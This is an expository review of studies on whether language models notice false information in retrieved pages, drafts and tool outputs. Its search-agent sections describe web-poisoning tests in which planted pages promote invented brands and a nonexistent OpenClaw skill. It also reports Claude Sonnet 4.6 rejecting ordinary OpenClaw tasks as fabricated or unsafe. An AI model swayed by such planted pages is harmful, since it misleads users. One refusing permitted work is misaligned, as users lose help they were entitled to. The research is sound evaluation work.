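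False alarms matter most when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented references, assumes that 2% of references are invented. At that rate, if a tool is no more than about 2.6 times as likely to flag an invented reference as a genuine one, at least 19 of every 20 flags are false alarms. GPT-4o's ratio on wrong page numbers was 1.7. The models in *HALLMARK* ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rarely flagged anything, to DeepSeek V3.2, which flagged most references. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance between flagging too little and flagging too much.

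### Planted errors are easier than natural ones

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (October 2026) allows a direct comparison, because the same scoring system judged both planted and natural errors. The system decides whether to show or withhold answers that GPT-5.1 produces by querying a database. The researchers took correct answers and planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. Simple rules caught four kinds every time, such as a query that used a nonexistent table. The other four depended mainly on a language model's judgment:

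| Planted error | Withheld with the error (%) | Same answers withheld without it (%) | Newly withheld because of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time period | 90.0 | 41.7 | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong type of calculation | 75.0 | 38.3 | 26 of 37 |
| Different question answered | 75.0 | 33.3 | 29 of 40 |
| Part of the question unanswered | 70.0 | 33.3 | 28 of 40 |

The system had already withheld a third or more of these answers when they were correct. The last column excludes those answers. Of the answers it originally showed, the system withheld 70% to 91% once they contained an error, so it did respond to the planted errors.

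It responded much less to GPT-5.1's own mistakes and barely detected them, withholding 43.7% of the wrong answers and 35.7% of the correct ones. On a second set of questions, it withheld 54.8% and 49.0%, respectively.

One reason is that the researchers planted the kinds of error that the checks were designed to catch. A natural mistake may use a real table and a valid calculation but the wrong definition of what the user asked for, so the checks have little to detect. The 43.7% also depends on a language model's labels of which answers were wrong. When the researchers relabeled the answers with a revised labeling system, 114 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong.

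Tests on published documents gave similar results. In the Nikkei study, GPT-5.4 did much worse on real errors than on planted ones. *When Auditors Fabricate* also cites a 2025 test by Son and colleagues on 83 published papers whose errors had led to a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's flags were correct.

Editing before publication may have left only the harder errors in these documents, but it cannot explain the database study's result, because that study used GPT-5.1's wrong answers without filtering out the obvious ones.

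## Search agents and misleading web pages

Some web pages are written to deceive readers, whereas the mistakes in the newspaper articles and database answers were unintentional. A search agent, which is a language model that decides for itself what to search for and when to answer, may read such pages alongside ordinary ones. It can search again when something looks wrong, and it can see which site published each page. Most of the models in the earlier experiments could do neither. But with search agents, researchers no longer control everything the model reads.

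### Manipulated pages among ordinary results

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in June with a framework called SearchGEO. They wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For each request they chose a target for the manipulated pages to promote, usually an invented brand. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the pages in the style of real search results, and people then removed signs of machine writing. The background facts on each page were true, and only the claims about the target were false.

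An agent's first search returned up to ten stored Google results, with one or three of them replaced by manipulated pages. If a later search differed enough from the first, it returned only ordinary results from the live web. The false share was about 10% or 30% at first, and fell if the agent made such a search. Each model handled every request once with ordinary results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, for a total of 308 cases per model, 264 of them manipulated.

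GPT-5.4 mini also judged whether each final answer recommended the target. A recommendation counted even if it came with a caveat such as "consult a professional". With ordinary results, no model recommended a target. The table gives the percentage of manipulated cases in which a model recommended the target.

| Model | All six manipulations | One page with apparent authority | Three apparently independent pages | Three pages linked by citations |
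|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

The overall rates depend heavily on which manipulations are included. The three manipulations not shown separately hid the false claim from human visitors to the page, and each succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash's rate would be 55% instead of 31.4%.

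Chen and colleagues also varied the number of manipulated pages for Gemini 3 Flash. The model recommended the target in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases with one, two and three apparently independent pages. Repeating the same source up to three times made almost no difference, although it raised the share of manipulated pages just as much. The position of the pages in the results had no significant effect either. The model's recommendations depended on how many different sources seemed to agree. This is compatible with the news experiment by Metales and colleagues, where the identical reports that persuaded some models carried the names of different outlets.

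Prompting models to scrutinize sources and cross-check claims lowered the overall rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. It did not help Gemini against the three pages linked by citations (65.9% without the prompt, 68.2% with it). Gemini may have counted these pages as the two or three independent sources that the prompt called for.

Some answers did not recommend the target but still moved toward it. The judge scored how far each answer had shifted from a reference answer, and Chen and colleagues counted a "silent shift" when manipulation raised the score by at least 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. With the linked pages, this happened in 15.0% of the answers that did not recommend the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight such shifts in 264 cases, or 3.0%. But the hidden manipulations, which rarely produced a recommendation, also produced shifts in 2.5%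 to 2.7% of the remaining answers. Ordinary variation between runs could explain rates this low, so Claude's eight shifts are weak evidence of influence.

### Safe models that fail in opposite directions

A model can avoid recommending a false product without detecting anything wrong. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some of the manipulated pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages, but they do not count how often it did so. GPT-5.4 mini searched less (1.4 times per request, compared with Claude's 2.3), and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on stored knowledge. Searching more was not enough by itself to avoid the false product, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times on average and still recommended it in 9.1% of cases.

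Stored knowledge is less useful for new products. In a further test, the two safest models had to recommend a skill (an add-on) for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Three manipulated pages promoted a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in all ten scenarios and gave the command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it.

However, Claude also failed to give a useful answer in any of the ten scenarios when the search results were ordinary. In eight of them, it rejected OpenClaw itself, or the use of a skill for it, as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten properly, with no false alarms, but it missed every false claim in the manipulated pages. Claude accepted none of those claims, so a test with only manipulated pages would have given it a perfect score and not shown its high false alarm rate.

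Claude's rejections of legitimate material depended on the software and the task. It rejected nothing legitimate in 11 checks with other software, and it stopped rejecting OpenClaw when four of the tasks were changed to only require reading information, though it usually still gave no useful answer. In Verma's audit of legal citations, Claude models had the lowest false alarm rates. GPT-5.4 mini failed more generally, accepting 17 of 18 invented skills across three products. The larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

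SearchGEO scores only the final answer. A later benchmark, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), also evaluates the agent's steps, because an agent that reads a manipulated page may later verify or revise what it found there.

### One false article in an invented web

The manipulation in SearchGEO promotes a product, so there is often no single true answer for it to replace. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, invented a whole web so that each question would have a known true answer, as in the earlier tests. They had GPT-5 generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, and removed questions it could answer without searching. Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions ten times each, with and without one extra false article at the top of the first ten search results.

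That article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The models could search and read without limit, but they rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and their confidence stayed high when their answers were wrong.

This effect is much larger than would be expected from the share of false articles. GPT-4.1 answered every health question correctly in one of Amirshahi and colleagues' tests when 20% of the passages were false, while here the added article was only 10% of the first results. One reason is that GPT-5 could not use stored knowledge about invented subjects. It probably also mattered that no single true article contained the complete answer, so the model had to combine several, while the false article made detailed claims about the exact topic.

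The share of false text the model read may also have been well above 10%. Each search returned only titles, short summaries and site names, and the model chose which articles to open. If it opened the false article and one other, half of the articles it read in full were false. The number of added articles was fixed, but this did not determine the total amount of misinformation, because 43% of the sites were unreliable by design even in the standard condition.

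### Judging a claim by its source

When neither a model's stored knowledge nor other documents can settle a question, the source of a claim may be the only clue that it is false. Models have sensible preferences between conflicting sources. For example, Schuster and colleagues found that they prefer information from governments and newspapers.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, asked whether models also use such judgments to reject a claim that nothing contradicts. Their benchmark, published in August 2025, uses documents that GPT-4o wrote in the style of seven sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants. The documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each has a web address or other source label, and the prompt includes irrelevant documents and a warning to ignore untrustworthy ones. There are three tasks:

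- Only an untrustworthy document answers the question, and the model should decline to answer.
- A reliable and an unreliable document give different answers, and the model should choose the reliable one.
- The model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out what appears only in the unreliable one.

This table gives the error rates, in percent, when the unreliable document came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for satire and provocation. In the last two tasks, the reliable document came from Britannica.

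| Model | Only source | Contradicted by Britannica | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica's claim over 4chan's, but it repeated 4chan's claim 99.2% of the time when no other document answered the question. Most of the models tested evidently used the source to choose between two claims, but not to reject a claim when it was the only one available. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at rejecting such claims, but it still repeated those from fan fiction 71.3% of the time.

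The first task counts a reply such as "a forum post gives the budget as $9.5 billion" as an error because the model did not decline, even though the reply gives the figure's source. This is strict, but the prompt did tell the models to decline.

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks, but their results clearly support this only for contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 all reason before answering. When there was only one source, o4-mini and o3 made more errors than Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason first. In the summaries, o3 made more errors than GPT-4o for every pairing of a reliable source with 4chan, fan fiction or an anonymous document. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same family.

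The models could correctly rank the sources by reliability when asked, so their errors did not come from an inability to judge it. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro described fan fiction as "not a factual source" in its reasoning, but its summary still included a grant program that only the fan fiction mentioned.

A second version of the contradiction task used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with a small invented detail added to each. Error rates were higher than with the synthetic documents, at 28.8% for GPT-4o and 24.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the paired articles were similar in style. But nearly all of Gemini's errors came from declining to answer, which it did 22% of the time and which the benchmark counts the same as repeating the false detail. Gemini had detected the conflict in these cases. When asked why it declined,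 it typically answered that the documents disagreed, and sometimes that Reuters was more trustworthy.

### Misleading posts instead of planted errors

Real pages often mislead without containing a false statement. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a benchmark built from 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates. The fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated the claims, and the researchers sorted them into true and false. They then collected 16,331 related Reddit posts.

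The researchers labeled each post by its effect on a model, because nobody had planted errors in the posts. GPT-4 read each post and decided whether it agreed with the claim. The post was "supporting" if this gave the right verdict (16.4% of posts), "misleading" if it gave the wrong one (11.1%), and "unrelated" otherwise. A misleading post can therefore be accurate. For example, one post reports job figures from 2024, which led models to misjudge a claim about the 2000s. A model would be wrong to flag this post as false, but it does need to notice the date.

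The prompt warned the models that the context might be irrelevant or incorrect. These are the percentages of claims they classified correctly:

| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |
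| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |

All eight models in the study did worse with retrieved posts than without them. Most of these losses were small, and they reflect the use of Reddit as a source more than retrieval in general. Only 36.1% of the claims had even one supporting post, so retrieval could do little to help with the rest. Even unrelated posts, which weren't misleading, lowered Llama 3's accuracy to about 50%.

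The scores in the last column are much lower partly because the researchers kept posts that had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, and other models tend to read those posts similarly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed substantially with GPT-4 about which posts were supporting or misleading. The scores show that models share these weaknesses, but they don't measure how often a typical web page would mislead them.

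Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 of the claims to four people, first without a post and then with one. The accuracy of the two with expertise in related fields stayed about the same. The other two knew little about politics and became more accurate, whereas the models became less accurate on the same claims. This is weak evidence that people handle misleading text better than models do, because the sample is tiny and the posts had been selected for misleading a model. Posts selected for misleading people might have given the opposite result. The participants also knew that almost every post was either supporting or misleading, and were reminded in the instructions that they did not have to change their first verdict.

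### Chatbots and state propaganda

The most realistic of these tests used commercial chatbots on the live web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In mid-July 2026, they asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. For each story, they asked a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled.

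An answer counted as a debunking only if it opened by answering correctly or challenging the false premise, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time on average, more often than the AI summaries at the top of search pages. They were also less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a false story completely unchallenged.

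This is closer to a detection rate for current products than any other finding on web search here, because a debunking normally had to address the false claim directly. It still doesn't measure how often chatbots detect errors in retrieved documents, because the user supplied the false premise in half the questions and nobody controlled how many of the pages each chatbot read were false. The test also included no surprising but true stories, so it cannot show whether a chatbot was recognizing false stories or was skeptical of everything.

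Some chatbots did use the source as a clue. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in those that succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or they may have been most of what was available online about the harder stories.

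NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This agrees with the experiments that deliberately raise the share of false documents. On the live web, however, stories with few reliable sources may also be newer or more obscure, which would make them harder for a model to check in any case.

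## Errors that distort reasoning even after they are noticed

After noticing an error, a model still has to find the right answer with the false text still in its prompt. Most experiments on this step use wrong solutions to mathematics problems or false results from software tools, not retrieved documents. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong draft solutions. They found that these drafts can lower a model's accuracy even when the prompt labels them as wrong or the model has rejected them. They call this effect contextual drag.

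### Wrong drafts in the prompt

The tests, published in March 2026, covered eight tasks: four mathematics contests, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about computer code and a number puzzle. Cheng and colleagues had open models answer the questions with nothing else in the prompt. They took the three best models on each task and kept only the questions to which those models had given at least two right and two wrong answers. They used the wrong answers as the drafts, so the drafts contain mistakes that capable models made naturally rather than planted errors.

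Each model then answered the questions with zero, one or two wrong drafts. It had to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake, and give a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It then had to write a complete solution and could reuse any sound ideas from the draft. The table shows the percentage of right answers on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, and MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues ran the closed models only on the contests because of the cost.

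| Model | AIME 2024: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | MMLU-Redux: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.75 | 98.75 | 95.00 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 88.75 | 88.13 | 86.25 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.75 | 67.50 | 63.13 | 67.25 | 32.74 | 20.09 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.25 | 43.75 | 43.75 | 67.59 | 42.26 | 31.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.00 | 41.25 | 30.00 | 70.62 | 40.53 | 21.97 |
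| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.88 | 17.50 | 21.25 | 58.86 | 22.73 | 12.83 |

The score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.88% to 17.50% on AIME 2024 when it was given one wrong draft, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.75%. The AIME 2024 figures cover only 10 problems, each answered 16 times, but GPT-OSS-20B also lost 27 to 38 points on the other three contests.

The evidence of an effect is much weaker for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro lost no more than four points on any contest. GPT-5 lost about six points on two of them, or roughly one problem on each.

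Much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in score seems to come from the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction but left the draft in the prompt, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.50% to 41.25%. The draft alone lowered the score by about 11 points, and the instruction lowered it by another 24. Checking makes the responses longer, which may lower accuracy. But on the number puzzle the instruction made almost no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised Nemotron-32B's score by 10 points.

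GPT-OSS-20B also became gradually less accurate when it tried to improve its answer over repeated rounds, each time seeing its previous answer and writing a new one. Taking a majority vote among independent answers steadily raised its accuracy.

### Copied structure in the Game of 24

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to measure how a draft influences the new answer, which lower accuracy does not show. In this puzzle, the player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must combine all four by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24. A tree can represent any answer, with the numbers at its tips and an operation wherever two branches join. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one item.

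Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the wrong draft is (8 + 4) × (6 − 3), which makes 36. One change, from minus to division, gives (8 + 4) × (6 ÷ 3), which makes 24 and keeps most of the draft's structure. The answer (8 − 6) × (4 × 3) also makes 24 but is four changes away from the draft, two in the operations and two in the numbers.

For each puzzle, the researchers measured how close the wrong draft was to answers a model wrote after reading it and to answers the same model wrote without it. On average, the answers written after reading the draft were closer to it, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, and also when the researchers removed the permission to reuse sound ideas. An average can't show whether the models borrowed a little from the draft every time or copied it outright in some answers.

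### Knowing that the draft is wrong

The simplest explanation for contextual drag would be that models fail to notice the mistake. Cheng and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, the prompt repeatedly labeled the draft's final answer "INCORRECT" and warned the model not to copy it. In the other, they went back to the ordinary responses and kept only those in which the model had itself given the draft a verdict of "incorrect". The results, in percent correct:

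| Task and model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labeled wrong | Wrong draft, model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2024: GPT-OSS-120B | 66.2 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| AIME 2024: Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.2 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| AIME 2024: GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
| Game of 24: Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
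| Game of 24: GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 62.6 | 80.8 |
| Game of 24: Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 60.5 | 70.3 |
| Game of 24: GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 | 79.0 |

The label helped most of these models but rarely restored their full accuracy. It did not help GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, and it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on all four contests.

On MMLU-Redux, most models scored higher with an incorrect draft labeled as such than with no draft. Nemotron-32B's score, for example, rose from 67.2% to 80.3%. Cheng and colleagues note that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. The label may also have made the questions easier by ruling out one option.

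In the Game of 24, three of the four models returned to nearly their original accuracy, or slightly above it, once they had judged the draft wrong. Most of the lost accuracy came from responses in which they had not noticed the mistake. Even when they had noticed it, their answers generally stayed closer to the draft, so borrowing a draft's structure does not always make an answer wrong.

The result was different for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, where it scored 28.5% after rejecting the draft, recovering only a third of what it had lost. On GPQA, it scored 25.0% after rejecting the draft and 44.8% with no draft. The difference between the tasks may come from how easily a model can check its new answer. Simple arithmetic is enough to check that an expression makes 24, but contest problems have no such check.

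The last column probably makes noticing look more useful than it is. A model is more likely to recognize a mistake in a problem it could have solved anyway, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the selection favors good responses. This would help explain why Nemotron-32B did better after rejecting a draft than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B's low scores are stronger evidence. They fell well short even though the selection should have raised them, so noticing the error was clearly not enough for that model on hard problems.

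### Mixed drafts and partial remedies

Correct drafts can also help. A single one raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2024 from 51.88% to 73.12%. Cheng and colleagues then gave the models up to four drafts in every mixture of right and wrong, which is similar to varying the share of false documents. When all the drafts were wrong, accuracy fell further as their number grew. Adding correct drafts generally raised accuracy substantially, but GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-32B still struggled on GPQA and the programming test when wrong drafts outnumbered right ones.

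One remedy is to clean up the draft before using it. In the better of two versions, the model writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, copies out only the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the strategy, and then solves the problem with that extract. On AIME 2024, this brought GPT-OSS-20B back to 53.12%, slightly above its score with no draft. On the programming test, it scored 49.73%, compared with 61.34% with no draft. The method also needs several calls to the model. If it only restores the original accuracy, discarding the draft would work as well with fewer calls, but the system would lose the benefit of correct drafts.

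The other remedy is training. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples. In half of them the draft was wrong, and the model learned to say so and then solve the problem as if it had never seen the draft. In the other half the draft was right, and the model learned to reuse its answer. The results in percent correct, with one draft in the prompt:

| Contest | Wrong draft: before training | Wrong draft: after | Correct draft: before training | Correct draft: after |
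|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

The trained model did better with wrong drafts but lost 22 to 28 points with correct ones. On AIME 2024, its accuracy with a correct draft was close to its accuracy without a draft before training, so it apparently made little use of drafts after training. If these rates hold, the training raises overall accuracy on AIME 2024 only when at least about half of the drafts are wrong, and on the other three contests only when more than 80% are wrong.

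Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised accuracy by just 1.9 to 5.0 points when drafts were wrong. The training did not specifically teach the model what to do after finding a mistake.

### From drafts to search results

Unlike a retrieved document, a draft solution attempts the very problem the model has to solve, and the prompt presents it as something to build on. The problem also contains everything needed for the answer, so a capable model can in principle reject a wrong draft and start again. A model that rejects a false date in a retrieved document can recover the true date only from its own knowledge or another document.

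Flagging a passage does not remove it from the prompt, and this is the part most likely to apply to retrieved documents. The losses would probably differ in size, since a document that states one false fact offers much less reasoning to copy than a draft does. A retrieved analysis with a faulty calculation would be closer to a draft.

Search agents sometimes reject a false claim while reasoning and then repeat it in their answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues had 14 models answer 418 factual questions by searching the web, while another model rewrote the search results to contain a false answer. They reported that some agents questioned a search result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but still gave the user the false one. The agents rarely warned the user of the conflict.

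The agents adopted 68.0% of the plausible false answers (such as the name of a former German chancellor), 36.9% of the invented or absurd ones, and 12.6% of those that belonged to an unrelated question. Even when a model had answered a question correctly without searching, the plausible false answers replaced the right one 56.4% of the time. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates were 33.3% to 40.0%.

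Some of this trust is reasonable, because many of the questions have answers that change over time. But the rate stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

Reasoning before answering reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Qwen3 235B gave up 44.1% of its right answers with thinking mode on, compared with 66.4% with it off, and Qwen3 30B gave up 38.5%, compared with 75.2%. Instructing the agents to verify tool results also made them adopt false results less often, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct.

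### False results from calculators

Models can often check a calculation themselves. Yang and colleagues also altered a program that the models used for arithmetic, making every number it printed wrong. On problems they could solve without the program, the models adopted errors of 1% to 100% in 33.5% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini could solve 93.1% of the problems without the program but adopted the false result on about half of those.

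*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, October 2026) looked more closely at what happens when a model checks a false tool result. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic. Hidden software replaced at most one tool result per problem with a false one. Both models answered every graded problem correctly when no results were replaced. With one false result, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%.

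The researchers then compared this setup with three others. In the first, the system always asked the model to review its work before accepting the answer. In the second, the model could ask a fresh copy of itself to review a result. In the third, it could call a tool that checked the result by a different method. In this table, a check is any visible attempt to verify the false result, including repeating the calculation. The last three columns combine the results for both models.

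| Setup | Haiku 4.5 correct | Sonnet 5 correct | Trials with a check | Correct after a check | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 21 of 29 | 22 of 27 | – | – | – |
| Compulsory review | 28 of 28 | 27 of 27 | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 23 of 29 | 20 of 25 | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional checking tool | 23 of 29 | 22 of 26 | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

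When a model explicitly detected a false result and started the problem again, it got the right answer in all 81 attempts that Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi could grade. They do not give an overall rate of explicit detection, and they note that some agents silently corrected the answer.

In this experiment, the models failed mostly because they did not check. When they did check, 126 of 128 answers were right. They called the optional fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the optional checking tool in 19 of 55. In one trial, Sonnet correctly calculated that 84 × 86 + 16 is 7,240 but then accepted the tool's incorrect output that 7,240 is divisible by 19. After a compulsory review, Sonnet did the division itself and found a remainder of 1.

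The near-perfect success after a check depends on the problems being easy enough for the models to solve without tools and on the tool giving a false result only once. In 11 of the 55 compulsory reviews, the model repeated the same call and received the true value, so it may have recovered without recognizing an error. The prompt also discouraged independent checks by telling the models to use tools instead of calculating by hand.

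*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a detection rate, though for different tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen3 model, each in a version that reasons at length and one that does not. The agents treated a tool's output as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an explicit error message, and in 58.8% when it was a plausible but false value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, partly because the tools sometimes produced errors of their own.

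The reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, so an agent can change course without having said that anything is wrong. They completed the tasks no more often, which suggests that changing course does not by itself lead to the right result.

Asking the agents in the prompt to check every result did not raise the detection rate. The compulsory review in *When Tools Lie* may have worked better because it came as a separate step after the model had answered. But the tasks were also very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

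### Errors that show up only inside the model

When a model repeats a false value without comment, it may have missed the error, or it may have registered the error internally without acting on it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (August 2026), Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk tried to tell these apart with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text (its activations). They trained the probe to distinguish prompts that contain an error from those that don't.

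The prompts were arithmetic problems with two to four steps, in which software had replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. For instance, the first step might give 3 × 12 as 37, and the next step would use that result. The five kinds of error included answers that were off by one, in the wrong unit or ten times too large. The tests covered four small Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one both with and without its thinking mode.

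Goel and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it rates a random prompt with an error above a random prompt without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe's best scores were between 0.985 and 0.997. It scored at least 0.916 on kinds of error that were missing from its training, so it had not just memorized what each kind looks like.

The same probe could not predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer. Among prompts with an error, its output was about equally high whether or not the error had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and it scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at distinguishing the two cases.

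The models' stated confidence was no more useful. Without the thinking mode, no model expressed doubt in any of its 258 responses. When asked for a confidence score, they almost always gave a very high or very low one, and they were wrong about as often when the score was high as when it was low.

The failure to predict wrong answers is less certain than the success in detecting errors. Even without an error, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems (13% with the thinking mode), so there were few right answers that an error could turn wrong. The published percentages fit a set of 86 problems, which would mean at most 27 such answers per model. With so few, a weak ability to predict wrong answers could easily be missed.

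The probe shows only that a classifier can detect the error from information in the model's activations, which is all that Goel and colleagues claim. The model may never use that information, so the probe also does not prove that the model "knows" about the error in the ordinary sense.

They also tried to act on the probe's warnings, with limited success. On 65 problems with Qwen2.5 3B, adding an instruction to recheck the work neither corrected any wrong answers nor made any right ones wrong. Having the model redo the earlier step corrected 21 final answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. Redoing the step often removed the planted value, but a model that fails most such problems is likely to replace one wrong value with another. Sampling four versions of the next step and keeping the one with the least error-like activations corrected four answers and made one correct answer wrong.

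An operator could therefore use an internal probe to detect that something in the context is false, even when the model's answer shows no sign of it. The operator could not tell from the probe whether the answer is wrong or what the right answer is. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models do not normally have.

### Replacement answers that are also wrong

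Doubting an answer helps only if the model replaces it with a better one. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, May 2026) examined what models produce when they revise an answer. Either a model reviewed its own answer, or three copies of it debated over five rounds, seeing each other's answers. The researchers counted a "detection" whenever the answer changed. This is a much looser criterion than requiring the model to flag an error explicitly, since an answer can also change through random variation or a slip in recalculation.

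They analyzed 14 combinations of model, test and method. In every one of them, more than half of the changed answers were wrong:

| Model and test | Method | Changed answers | New answer wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | Debate | 426 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4.1, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Debate | 431 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | Debate | 586 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | Self-review | 126 | 65.9 |
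| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | Debate | 116 | 53.4 |

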